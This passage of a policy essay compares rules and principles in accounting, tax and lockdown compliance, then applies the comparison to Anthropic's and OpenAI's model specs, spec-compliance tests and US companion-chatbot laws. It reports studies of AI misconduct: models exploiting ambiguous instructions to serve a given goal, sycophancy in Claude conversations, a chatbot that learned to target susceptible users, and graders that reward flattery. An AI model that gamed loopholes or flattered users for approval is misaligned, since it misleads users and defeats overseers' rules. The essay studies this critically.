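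Regulators may also be reluctant to use a principle. Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, established in 1991, could require accounts to give a "true and fair view" even if they met every specific rule. By 2001, it had never used this power against creative compliance and had enforced the standard on substance only once, against a small company. McBarnet thinks the panel feared losing in court, which would have encouraged others to copy any scheme it had challenged.

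Even a successful prosecution could help companies avoid the rules. In 1981, prosecutors won convictions against directors of the company Argyll for including in its accounts a business that it controlled in practice but hadn't finished acquiring. The government then emphasized that companies must follow the legal definitions exactly. Companies used this to argue that they were required, not just allowed, to leave out businesses they had designed to fall outside the definition of a subsidiary.

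### What principles require

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which was then relying more on principles to regulate banks and other financial firms. Black argues that principles work only if regulators explain their goals clearly and enforce them predictably, firms and regulators trust each other, and firms want to do more than the minimum. The last condition is a serious obstacle here, because a company that maximizes engagement up to a limit is by definition doing the minimum.

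Black sees a paradox in the fact that principles can help create trust but can't work without it. Another paradox is that principles are supposed to give firms flexibility, but firms may become very cautious if they can't tell what enforcers will accept. Regulators can become cautious too, particularly when politicians don't support tough enforcement.

After the banking crisis of 2008, FSA officials said that principles don't work with "individuals who have no principles". McBarnet replies that critics were confusing principles with lenient supervision. The FSA had set broad goals and trusted banks to decide how to meet them, but a regulator can also enforce broad goals strictly. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence against trusting banks than against regulating by principles.

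A different objection is that a vague law lets the people it regulates decide what it requires. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying how to prevent it. Employers created written policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. As these measures spread, judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they worked. In Edelman's account, employers had helped define what counted as obeying the law, so they didn't need to evade it.

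People can also use a rule's purpose to excuse breaking it. For *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021) interviewed 47 people in the United Kingdom about the first Covid-19 lockdown, and 38 admitted breaking the restrictions. Many argued that they had respected the spirit of the rules, for example by weighing the risk of their actions against the purpose of the restrictions. One man said he and his neighbors had broken the rules "in the detail of the law but maybe not in the spirit".

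Meers and colleagues chose a varied sample rather than a representative one, so the figures can't show how common this was. They also don't show that the excuses were insincere. The interviewees generally supported the aims of the lockdown, and some of what they did may have been harmless. But each person was judging their own case. Many were angry with a senior government adviser who had traveled more than 200 miles to a family property, and accused him of using the letter of the rules to defeat their spirit. The government had defended the trip as consistent with both the letter and the spirit of the rules.

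Picciotto raises the deeper problem that people may honestly disagree about a law's purpose. Sir William Vestey, a meat importer, moved his company's headquarters to Argentina in 1915 to avoid British wartime taxes on its worldwide business. He told a royal commission that he didn't want to escape tax, only to pay the same as his foreign competitors. Tax officials could call this avoidance, while Vestey could claim he was correcting an unfairness, so an instruction to respect the spirit of the law wouldn't have settled the argument.

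### Combining rules with principles

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining rules and principles. He argued that precise rules give more certainty when the regulated activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake. When the activity is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, he thought binding principles would give more certainty, especially if rules served as examples. Picciotto supports writing the whole tax code this way, with broad principles and detailed rules that illustrate them without covering every case.

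Under Braithwaite's approach, the principle overrides the rule when the two conflict. Under the lease test, an accountant compared a number with 90 percent. Braithwaite's version might instead require companies to report any lease that works like a purchase on credit, and give 90 percent as an example. A lease at 89.9 percent would then not be automatically safe, because the auditor would still have to ask how it worked. An honest company would still know that a lease at 40 percent was probably fine.

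Repo 105 shows how this could fail. The accounting standard that applied to it already combined a general test with illustrative percentages, and Lehman relied on the percentages. British company law also had an overriding principle, the "true and fair view", but the panel responsible for it didn't use it against creative compliance. Calling a number an example makes little difference if companies and auditors treat it as a limit and no regulator objects.

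After Enron collapsed, US prosecutors agreed to postpone prosecuting Merrill Lynch, which had taken part in Enron's schemes, if the bank met certain conditions. It had to have a committee of senior executives review complex deals, and it couldn't take part in any deal intended to make a client's accounts misleading, even if the deal was technically legal. The procedure was precise enough for prosecutors to check whether the committee met, but the standard the committee applied was broad. The bank faced prosecution if it ignored the agreement.

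### When an uncertain limit works better

The earlier example of a company that gains engagement of 10x − 5x² can show why enforcement matters. Without any rule, the company chooses x = 1 and gets 5. Suppose a precise rule limits x to 0.6, and any company that exceeds the limit always pays a fine of 1. At the limit, the company gets 4.2 and pays no fine. Beyond it, the company gets at most 5 − 1 = 4, so it stays at 0.6.

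Now suppose a principle replaces the rule, and nobody knows its exact limit. The chance of a fine is zero up to x = 0.4, rises evenly to 1 at x = 0.8, and stays there. At x = 0.6 it is one-half, so the principle is about as strict as the rule on average. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the chance is 2.5(x − 0.4). If the fine is F, the company's expected gain in that range is 10x − 5x² − 2.5F(x − 0.4), and its slope is 10 − 10x − 2.5F.

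With a fine of 2, the slope reaches zero at x = 0.5. There the company expects 3.75 in engagement minus a one-in-four chance of paying 2, or 3.25. Going to x = 1 would give it only 5 − 2 = 3, so it stops at 0.5, below where the precise rule would have held it. With a fine of 1, the best point in the uncertain range is x = 0.75, worth about 3.81. But the company goes to x = 1, where the fine is certain, because that gives it 5 − 1 = 4.

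| Fine | Precise limit at 0.6 | Uncertain limit between 0.4 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Goes to 1 | Goes to 1 |
| 1 | Stops at 0.6 | Goes to 1 |
| 2 | Stops at 0.6 | Stops at 0.5 |
| 2.4 | Stops at 0.6 | Stops at 0.4 |

When the fine is below 0.8, neither the rule nor the principle restrains the company. Between 0.8 and 1.6, only the rule does. Above 1.6, the principle restrains the company more than the rule does. A company that particularly dislikes risk would respond to the principle at a lower fine.

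Whether a fine deters a company depends on how likely the regulator is to impose it, as well as on its size. If a regulator pursues only half the violations it could, a fine of 2 has the same expected cost as a certain fine of 1. The company then ignores the principle, though it would still obey the precise rule. Britain's accounting panel had large powers but hardly used them, so companies had reason to treat the expected penalty as small. The chief financial officers who became more careful under a less precise standard behaved as if they expected a larger penalty.

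The example so far assumes that companies can't disguise what they do, and under that assumption the precise rule looks more reliable. Suppose lawyers can repackage behavior at x = 1 so that it officially counts as 0.6, as they did with leases. Escaping the limit raises the company's engagement from 4.2 to 5, so the disguise is worth up to 0.8 to the company. A larger fine doesn't help, because the company never officially breaks the rule. A regulator applying a principle can look past the disguise, but only if it has the staff, evidence and political support.

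Whether a principle or a precise rule works better therefore depends on enforcement. A principle can keep a company further from the limit than a precise rule would if regulators can examine what the company really does and are willing to impose large penalties. Where penalties are small or rare, a precise rule is safer, as long as it measures something expensive to disguise.

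## Detailed rules and broad principles in AI specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI have published specs that rely on rules and principles to different degrees. Anthropic gives its chatbot, Claude, a few absolute limits and otherwise explains what it wants and why. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and illustrates them with sample replies, although the latest version of its spec puts more weight on values. In accounting and tax, principles restrained companies only when someone enforced them. For a chatbot, much of the enforcement happens during training, when a grader, often another model, scores its replies.

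### What Anthropic fixes and what it leaves to judgment

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a few hard constraints that neither users nor businesses can override. Claude must never, for example, help anyone build weapons capable of causing mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, or produce sexual material involving children. None of these constraints concerns engagement. For almost everything else, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the considerations and decide.

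Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the constitution's approach as "a thorough explanation of our intentions and the reasons behind them". Anthropic grants that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test. It worries that they give bad results in situations nobody foresaw, and that a model trained to follow them even then may learn the wrong lesson. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when the advice was useless, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person, and do the same in other conversations.

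McBarnet's objection to precise rules was that unwilling companies get around them easily. Anthropic is worried about a model that obeys them.

According to the web edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the company wrote the text mainly for Claude to read. It covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also has specialized models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. At Meta, by contrast, a spokesman cited policies stricter than the rulebook contractors used.

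### How OpenAI moved toward values

OpenAI's 2025 versions were closer to a complete code. In February, OpenAI described one part, "Stay in bounds", as covering every reason for the model to refuse a request. By October, it was telling the model never to refuse unless the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions, required it. A complete list of prohibitions protects users from arbitrary refusals. It also creates the kind of definite limit that the constrained-maximum argument depends on, because users can ask for anything OpenAI left off the list.

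In March 2026, OpenAI gave several reasons for writing detailed rules. A model told only to "be helpful and safe" would settle the hard trade-offs itself, and people would have no written rule to debate. Models also rarely know much about a user's situation, so specific rules make their answers to similar questions more consistent. Finally, OpenAI wants readers to be able to tell clearly whether most answers follow the rules.

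Seven months later, OpenAI reorganized the spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules. Mowshowitz objects that some of the instructions OpenAI cut back as style, such as those to love humanity and be curious, were never just about style.

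OpenAI kept the red lines and the ranking of instructions. Mowshowitz still sees the text as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the contrast may have grown. To address loopholes, OpenAI expanded its discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and it told GPT, its new name for "the assistant", not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Previously, nobody could override the instruction to control side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, but users now can.

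OpenAI's sample replies usually pair an acceptable answer with a violation, often for a hard request near the limit. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new samples have obvious answers, so they don't show GPT what to do in difficult cases. The accounting evidence suggests that both kinds of sample have a drawback: those near the limit show exactly where it is, as the illustrative percentages did for Lehman Brothers, while easy ones leave the grader to decide where it is.

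According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models did not yet fully follow the new version and said it was exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. ChatGPT's behavior in the weeks after the change is therefore poor evidence for or against the new approach.

### Engagement, dependence and flattery

Anthropic says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase how much they use it or rely on it. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as a trusted friend does, and not because they feel compelled.

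Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but finished code is little use to someone who has said they want to become a better programmer. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while helping them find other sources. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't have it manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency. A companion chatbot that pleaded with users not to leave would probably break this rule. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it wanted "to say one more thing", a milder tactic that is harder to classify.

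OpenAI addresses engagement optimization in several places. A root-level rule in its October 2025 specification forbids the model to pursue revenue or sell upgrades for the company. In its example of a violation, a free-plan user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model urges them to pay. The open-ended list of forbidden goals doesn't include getting people to use ChatGPT more.

OpenAI's commitment about "non-beneficial time-on-site" concerns what it intends when it trains the model. Outsiders can check the rule on upgrades by reading ChatGPT's replies, but to check this commitment they would need to see how OpenAI weighted its reward signals and why it chose one version over another.

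Although users and developers can override the rule against sycophancy, OpenAI has promised that personalization in ChatGPT will never override any principle above the lowest level. A "friendly" personality can therefore change the tone but can't permit flattery. OpenAI encourages outside businesses to follow the same limit but doesn't require it. It gives them broad freedom because it expects businesses that restrict their users too much to lose customers. However, competition among companion apps could just as easily reward more flattery.

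In October 2025, OpenAI also added an instruction not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model. The October 2026 version, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns more generally that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in cases that people did not fully anticipate. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency. GPT should therefore raise points the user may have missed, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and let them decide.

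| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Claude | People inside and outside OpenAI |
| Firm limits | A short list of extreme acts | Red lines and root-level rules |
| Left to judgment | Most other behavior | Cases that instructions don't cover |
| Approval | No flattery or seeking engagement | Warns against optimizing for immediate approval |
| Dependence | Acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |

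Both companies appeal to what people would want on reflection. If someone were four hours into a nightly conversation, OpenAI's text would let GPT mention the time but leave the user to decide whether to continue. Neither company sets a maximum number of hours or messages, so no one can identify a breach from usage records alone.

OpenAI also says its spec describes the model, not the whole product. A spec like this can strictly govern a chatbot's replies without covering features such as the levels, streaks and notifications that xAI built into Ani.

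### How closely models follow their specs

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its own models with 596 short conversations covering 225 provisions of the spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the spec, the note and the tested model's reply, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

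| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe consider most of the improvement real, though the older models score slightly lower because OpenAI changed some rules after training them. They also warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test doesn't weight provisions by importance or by how often they matter.

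The test has fewer than three conversations per provision, so it shows little about any single rule. A model could fail every conversation on 29 of the 225 provisions and still score about 87 percent. The conversations are also simple and everyday, and none tries to trick the model. OpenAI has yet to add longer ones, so the test can't detect dependence that develops over weeks or safeguards that weaken during a long conversation.

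Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues ran a broader test in *SpecEval* (September 2025), covering 16 models from six developers. They divided the developers' published guidelines into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the replies. This sets a minimum standard, since a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by the company's own model. The researchers still found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Failing such a lenient test is informative, but passing it is weaker evidence of compliance, because a judge may overlook habits it shares with the model it is judging.

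Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Willison, found sycophantic behavior in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. In both, Claude often has only the user's account to go on, and there may be no agreed answer it can cite when it disagrees. The figures depend on how well Anthropic separated sycophancy from tact, the problem that Isley and colleagues raised. If the figures are roughly right, Claude regularly broke the constitution's rule against flattery on these subjects, so explaining a principle to a model doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

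### Conflicts, gaps and loopholes

Some failures arise because a spec is contradictory or unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (October 2025), Zhang and colleagues generated situations that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in situations where models disagreed strongly. Some of the principles involved contradicted each other, and others had several reasonable interpretations.

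Three models judged whether the replies followed OpenAI's spec, and they agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The cases were deliberately hard, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary replies. Still, OpenAI's spec is the more detailed of the two, and even its rules left the judges a lot to interpret.

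Models can also exploit ambiguity. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal and then an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. For example, a model told to hand over "some" of its supplies could comply literally by giving up one item. Stronger models could find the interpretation that served their goal, and those that exploited it reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity.

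A business could create the same conflict in a chatbot by telling it to keep users engaged while a rule forbids "excessive" flattery. Choi and colleagues supplied the goals themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would acquire such a goal from training on users' approval.

### Training on rules and training on reasons

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained chatbots on feedback from another model, which judged replies against written principles. In one version, the only principle was roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized well from it, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

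The result from Kundu and colleagues fits Braithwaite's proposal to combine binding principles with rules that serve as examples. But they studied a model's harmful answers and stated ambitions, not whether it flattered users or kept them talking.

Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated therapy users addresses that question more directly. Their filter with written principles did not clearly outperform the other three filters. But all four used the same model to judge what was harmful, so a better judge might have made more difference than changing the instructions did.

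Explaining the reasons for a rule is supposed to help a model apply it in new situations. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. For instance, a model trained not to flatter people about their business plans might learn only to criticize business plans. If it had learned that flattery is bad because it leaves people worse off, it could apply that reason when asked about a poem or a decision to quit a job. But a model could also learn to explain the reason fluently while still flattering people whenever training rewards it.

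### Why a trained model differs from a company avoiding tax

A model can get around a rule without knowing what the rule is for, or even having seen it. Training reinforces whichever of the model's varied replies the grader scores well, including any that defeat the rule's purpose. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned in this way to single out susceptible users without being told to.

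One argument against precise rules is weaker for AI models than for people. A tax lawyer can use a published threshold to work out what to change, but a model that is only learning from scores gains nothing from reading it. One argument for principles is also weaker. A finance chief may report more cautiously under a vague standard for fear that a regulator will object, but a model in training has no comparable reason for caution unless the grader gives questionable replies lower scores.

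The earlier arithmetic about uncertain limits still applies to a model in training. A deduction from the model's reward replaces the fine, and the chance that the grader penalizes a response replaces the chance of a fine. As with fines, a vague principle restrains the model only if the deduction is large. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight its spec carries in training.

In one respect, a company can enforce its rules on a model more thoroughly than a tax authority can on taxpayers, because it can grade every training reply. Grading each reply several times also makes the verdicts more consistent. If a grader has a 25 percent chance of objecting to a reply, the chance that most of five independent gradings will be objections is about 10 percent. A 75 percent chance rises to about 90 percent. Repeated grading therefore makes a principle work more like a fixed limit.

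### When the grader shares users' tastes

Repeated grading doesn't correct a bias that affects every verdict. Companies train their grading models too, and if that training rewards users' approval, a grader may start to rate flattery as warmth.

Suppose a principle forbids excessive flattery, and careful people would set the limit at 0.6. A biased grader scores every reply's flattery 0.2 too low, so it penalizes only replies whose actual flattery is above 0.8. If the penalty is strong enough, the trained model settles at 0.8, where engagement is 4.8 instead of 4.2, and the same grader rates it as fully compliant. If the company trains its next grader on even more user feedback, the limit could rise again without any change to the spec.

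A precise rule avoids this problem only when checking it requires no judgment. A program can count how many unprompted messages a chatbot sends, but it can't recognize flattery as mechanically. A grader would still have to interpret a more detailed rule on flattery.

There is little direct evidence on how biased companies' graders are. GPT-4o was lenient in El and Zou's experiment, where it overlooked some of the unsafe encouragement, but the experiment doesn't show that training on approval caused this. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions more often than people did, and a model that does this may be a poor judge of whether another model is too agreeable.

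Guo and Wolfe partly guarded against bias in the grader by writing sample replies, having people label them as compliant or not, and checking that the grading notes led to the same verdicts. This helps if the labelers follow the spec closely, but they could share the grader's bias if they are swayed by what they enjoy reading. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly.

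A company could test a grader on cases where independent reviewers think the user was wrong. For each case, the grader would compare two equally polite replies, one endorsing what the user did and the other disagreeing. A grader that preferred the endorsements would be unsuitable for enforcing a rule against flattery. This check is worthwhile because the A/B test of ChatGPT's April 2025 update failed for a similar reason, since it relied on the same user reactions that had encouraged flattery in training.

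### The company as author, interpreter and enforcer

In tax law, parliament writes the rules, the tax authority enforces them and courts settle disputes about their meaning. OpenAI and Anthropic do all three for their own specs. OpenAI compares its spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law, but independent judges make case law, while the people who interpret the spec work for a company that may profit from a generous interpretation. Staff from many departments, including safety, legal and product, contribute to the spec, and a broad group within the company approves the final changes, which makes it harder for one team to loosen a rule unnoticed.

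OpenAI argues that publishing its rules forces it to make any change explicit. That is largely true of specific wording, which is why outsiders could compare the 2024 and 2025 instructions on self-harm. It is less true of a word such as "non-beneficial". OpenAI could interpret that word more generously in training without editing the spec, so the public documents wouldn't show the change.

Better reporting of how models behave could reveal such a change. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a blog post for the research organization GovAI, Chan proposes that companies report how well their models follow each provision, before and after release, and publish accounts of serious violations. Chan acknowledges that pressure to report good results could lead companies to write vaguer provisions or omit those they expect their models to violate. Checking that a model never produces certain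 content is also easier than checking how it balances two principles.

Companies also have little independent guidance on writing specs. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers some and identifies eight open problems.

Detailed sample replies make it harder for a company to reinterpret its rules without anyone noticing. OpenAI's April 2025 spec, for example, includes a sample reply to a flawed haiku. If OpenAI began to tolerate uncritical praise for that haiku, anyone could give ChatGPT the same poem and compare its reply with the published one.

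## State chatbot laws and the products their definitions leave out

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 US states that had laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, and Hawaii added one in July. Most of these laws apply only to products that fit a definition, such as "companion chatbot". A company that wants to avoid such a law can't rewrite it as it could its own spec, but it can change its product, or lobby over the definition before the law passes.

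### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company offering it must disclose that it is AI. The company also needs a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. For users the company knows are minors, SB 243 also requires break reminders and bans sexually explicit material (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). People injured by a violation can sue.

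Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. Its short title is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, according to the office of its main sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, and protect only users under 18. Operators have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which sets these defaults for minors:

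- an hour at most in one continuous session
- two hours a day at most across all of one operator's companion chatbots
- no push notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with exceptions for users aged 16 and 17

California's law limits how long a child can use a chatbot per session and per day, and only a parent can change those limits, through an account linked to the child's. Such limits are unusual. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found that none of the bills then advancing required session limits. An operator's usage records would show whether it enforced California's limits. The law doesn't define how long a break has to be before a new session starts, so a child might be able to close the app for a minute and carry on. The daily limit would still apply, although the child could then switch to another company's chatbot.

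Other duties leave more to judgment. Operators have to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be sentient, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering a child in a way "disproportionate to the context". It's unclear whether these duties cover milder tactics, such as the "one more thing" hint that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

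The list also doesn't include points or levels like the ones xAI built into Ani. Colorado's new law prohibits giving minors points or rewards to encourage engagement. Hawaii prohibits this only when the rewards come "at unpredictable intervals", so a chatbot there could apparently reward a teenager after every tenth message.

If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, SB 1119 requires it to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This partly solves the problem that a chatbot can only suggest help, which the user may not seek. But the duty applies only when the operator judges that the danger exists, so an operator that is bad at detecting danger is required to act less often.

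SB 1119 deletes SB 243's specific duties toward known minors and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on January 1, so those duties could end six months before most of their replacements begin.

### Audits and penalties

Under SB 1119, operators that allow children have to get an independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers many companion apps, though they still have to follow the other rules.

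An operator may protect trade secrets by restricting an auditor's note-taking and copying. It has to publish a high-level summary of the results and send a more detailed summary to the state's attorney general. The attorney general can request the report itself for cause but has to keep it confidential. Parents and researchers therefore won't see most of what auditors find.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 20,000 children could cost up to $100 million. In the earlier model of fines, a penalty that large could make even a vague limit effective if prosecutors brought cases. Families can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

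### Capability, behavior and purpose

The Future of Privacy Forum describes three main ways of defining a companion chatbot. California defines it by capability. SB 243, as quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, covers AI that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". SB 1119 uses the same definition. SB 243 exempts some products, including customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, points out that for all other products, purpose doesn't decide whether the law applies.

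New York's definition depends on a chatbot's behavior, such as whether it remembers users between sessions or starts emotional conversations. The Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) similarly covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that does only two of the three falls outside the definition.

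The GUARD Act, a federal proposal, defines products by purpose, based on whether a company designed or marketed them to simulate companionship. Colorado uses a fourth approach. Its law applies to publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

One hypothetical product is a general assistant that helps with homework and code, remembers past conversations, and will discuss a breakup if the user mentions it, but never brings up emotions itself. Another is a companion app, marketed as a friend, that remembers its users and often asks how they are feeling.

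| Definition | Does it include the general assistant? | Does it include the companion app? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (California) | Probably, because it can sustain a relationship | Yes |
| Behavior (Hawaii) | No, because it asks no unprompted questions about emotions | Yes |
| Purpose (GUARD Act) | No, because the company neither designed nor sold it as a companion | Yes |
| Main function (Colorado) | Probably, though the company could argue that its main function is giving information | Yes |

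The definitions differ only in whether they cover general assistants, but some of the most serious allegations concern these products. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't sell as a companion, and so did the people who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A law that defines chatbots by their purpose would probably not have covered ChatGPT in either case.

### How a product could fall outside a definition

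If a law defines companion chatbots by their purpose, a company could avoid it most easily by relabeling its product, for example by selling its companion as a storytelling game or a wellness coach without changing the software. This wouldn't always work, because the GUARD Act's test also covers design, and prosecutors could point to internal documents such as the instructions in which xAI told Ani to be jealous.

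To escape a definition based on behavior, a company has to change its product, but the change may be small. In Hawaii, a companion app could stop asking unprompted questions about emotions and keep its memory and its intimate conversations. It could also end every reply with a question and argue that the question was part of a direct response. Dropping the unprompted questions might do some good, since they are one of the things that make a companion hard to stop using. But the company would also escape the duty to have a suicide protocol, which users need whether or not the chatbot asks such questions.

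To escape California's definition, a company would have to make its chatbot worse at relationships, for instance by removing its memory and personality, and would lose the engagement those features bring. The exemptions are easier to exploit. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a customer service bot may also chat about other subjects, and many bills don't specify which use determines whether it is exempt.

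A company could also move a companion inside a larger product, if the law exempts chatbots that are part of another service.

### Google's requests in Hawaii

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, and all but Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service. That exemption could have spared Google and Meta, which build chatbots into products people already use. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims and limited when a company had to treat a user as a minor.

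Transformer concluded that the similar wording suggested some coordination, though legislators also copy from one another. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska but didn't answer questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer he hadn't seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

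Google submitted a statement on Hawaii's bill for a hearing in February 2026. It is included in the file of written testimony that opens with Tolentino (2026), *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*. The company supported the bill, including its ban on using points to increase engagement, but recommended eight amendments. The table compares five of them with the final act.

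| What Google requested | What the final act does |
|---|---|
| Apply the bill only to services that "primarily" simulate conversation, and leave out systems built into other products | Uses the definition with three required behaviors |
| Protect only people with an account or profile | Does so |
| Remove a provision that Google read as allowing private lawsuits | Rules out private lawsuits |
| Remind users every three hours instead of every hour | Keeps hourly reminders for minors, or a permanent notice on the screen |
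| Wait a year before the law takes effect | Took effect at once |

Google got at least two of these five changes, but the comparison doesn't show that lawmakers made them because Google asked. The state attorney general's office also recommended changes. It suggested deleting a restriction on statements that "simulate emotional dependence", because the phrase was vague and the restriction might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The final act has no such restriction, and it adopts the office's suggested definition of "sexually objectify" almost word for word. The office may therefore have done more than Google to remove the restriction that mattered most for engagement.

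Aidgentic, which helps small businesses use AI, argued in the same file that a model's developer should be liable because companies that build on the model can't fix its flaws. The act instead protects the developer when another company uses its model to build a companion.

### Harmless tools and vague terms

Google had a reasonable argument for leaving out built-in systems, since someone using AI to summarize a report doesn't need a suicide protocol. Its examples were Google Maps, which uses AI to suggest places, and Google Docs, which can summarize long documents on request. In *NC Testimony HI SB 3001*, Bos (2026) objected on behalf of the trade association NetChoice that Hawaii's definition could reach products with "no plausible risk" of the harms in question. The law firm Crowell & Moring similarly warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that SB 243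 might cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants.

An exemption for everything inside another product is too broad, because it would cover Meta's companions, which are inside Instagram and WhatsApp. Lawmakers can instead exempt features by what they do. A Colorado committee took this approach in May 2026, when it adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026). The amendment exempted features within other software if they weren't designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, but it didn't exempt features of social media platforms. The full Senate made further amendments three days later.

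Companies also complain that they can't tell what the laws require. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, opposed Hawaii's bill partly because its "vague and subjective definitions" would create uncertainty. Precise definitions would reduce that uncertainty, but they would encourage creative compliance, as the 90 percent lease test did.

Vague duties are also legally vulnerable. The Hawaii attorney general's objection about emotional dependence could also apply to SB 1119's limits on flattery and emotional reliance. A court might strike down those provisions but uphold the one-hour limit, and SB 1119 provides that its remaining provisions would then stay in effect.

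### OpenAI's support for SB 1119

Some companies resisted regulation, but OpenAI supported two California proposals. In January 2026, it and Common Sense Media merged two competing ballot initiatives into one. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the combined measure would have required companies to prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance with children. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, although the bill was named after the boy whose parents were suing the company.

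OpenAI's main reason was that the bill protected teenagers without cutting them off from a tool that most of them use for learning and productivity. The company already offered teenagers a version of ChatGPT with parental controls and break reminders, and its rules for users under 18 barred the chatbot from romance and from encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI would therefore have to change relatively little to meet many of the new duties, and its competitors would have to meet them too.

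The company did not include the time limits in its list of provisions it supported, and it hoped that later work would "improve key provisions". It also called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers. The final text lets operators with effective safeguards turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17.

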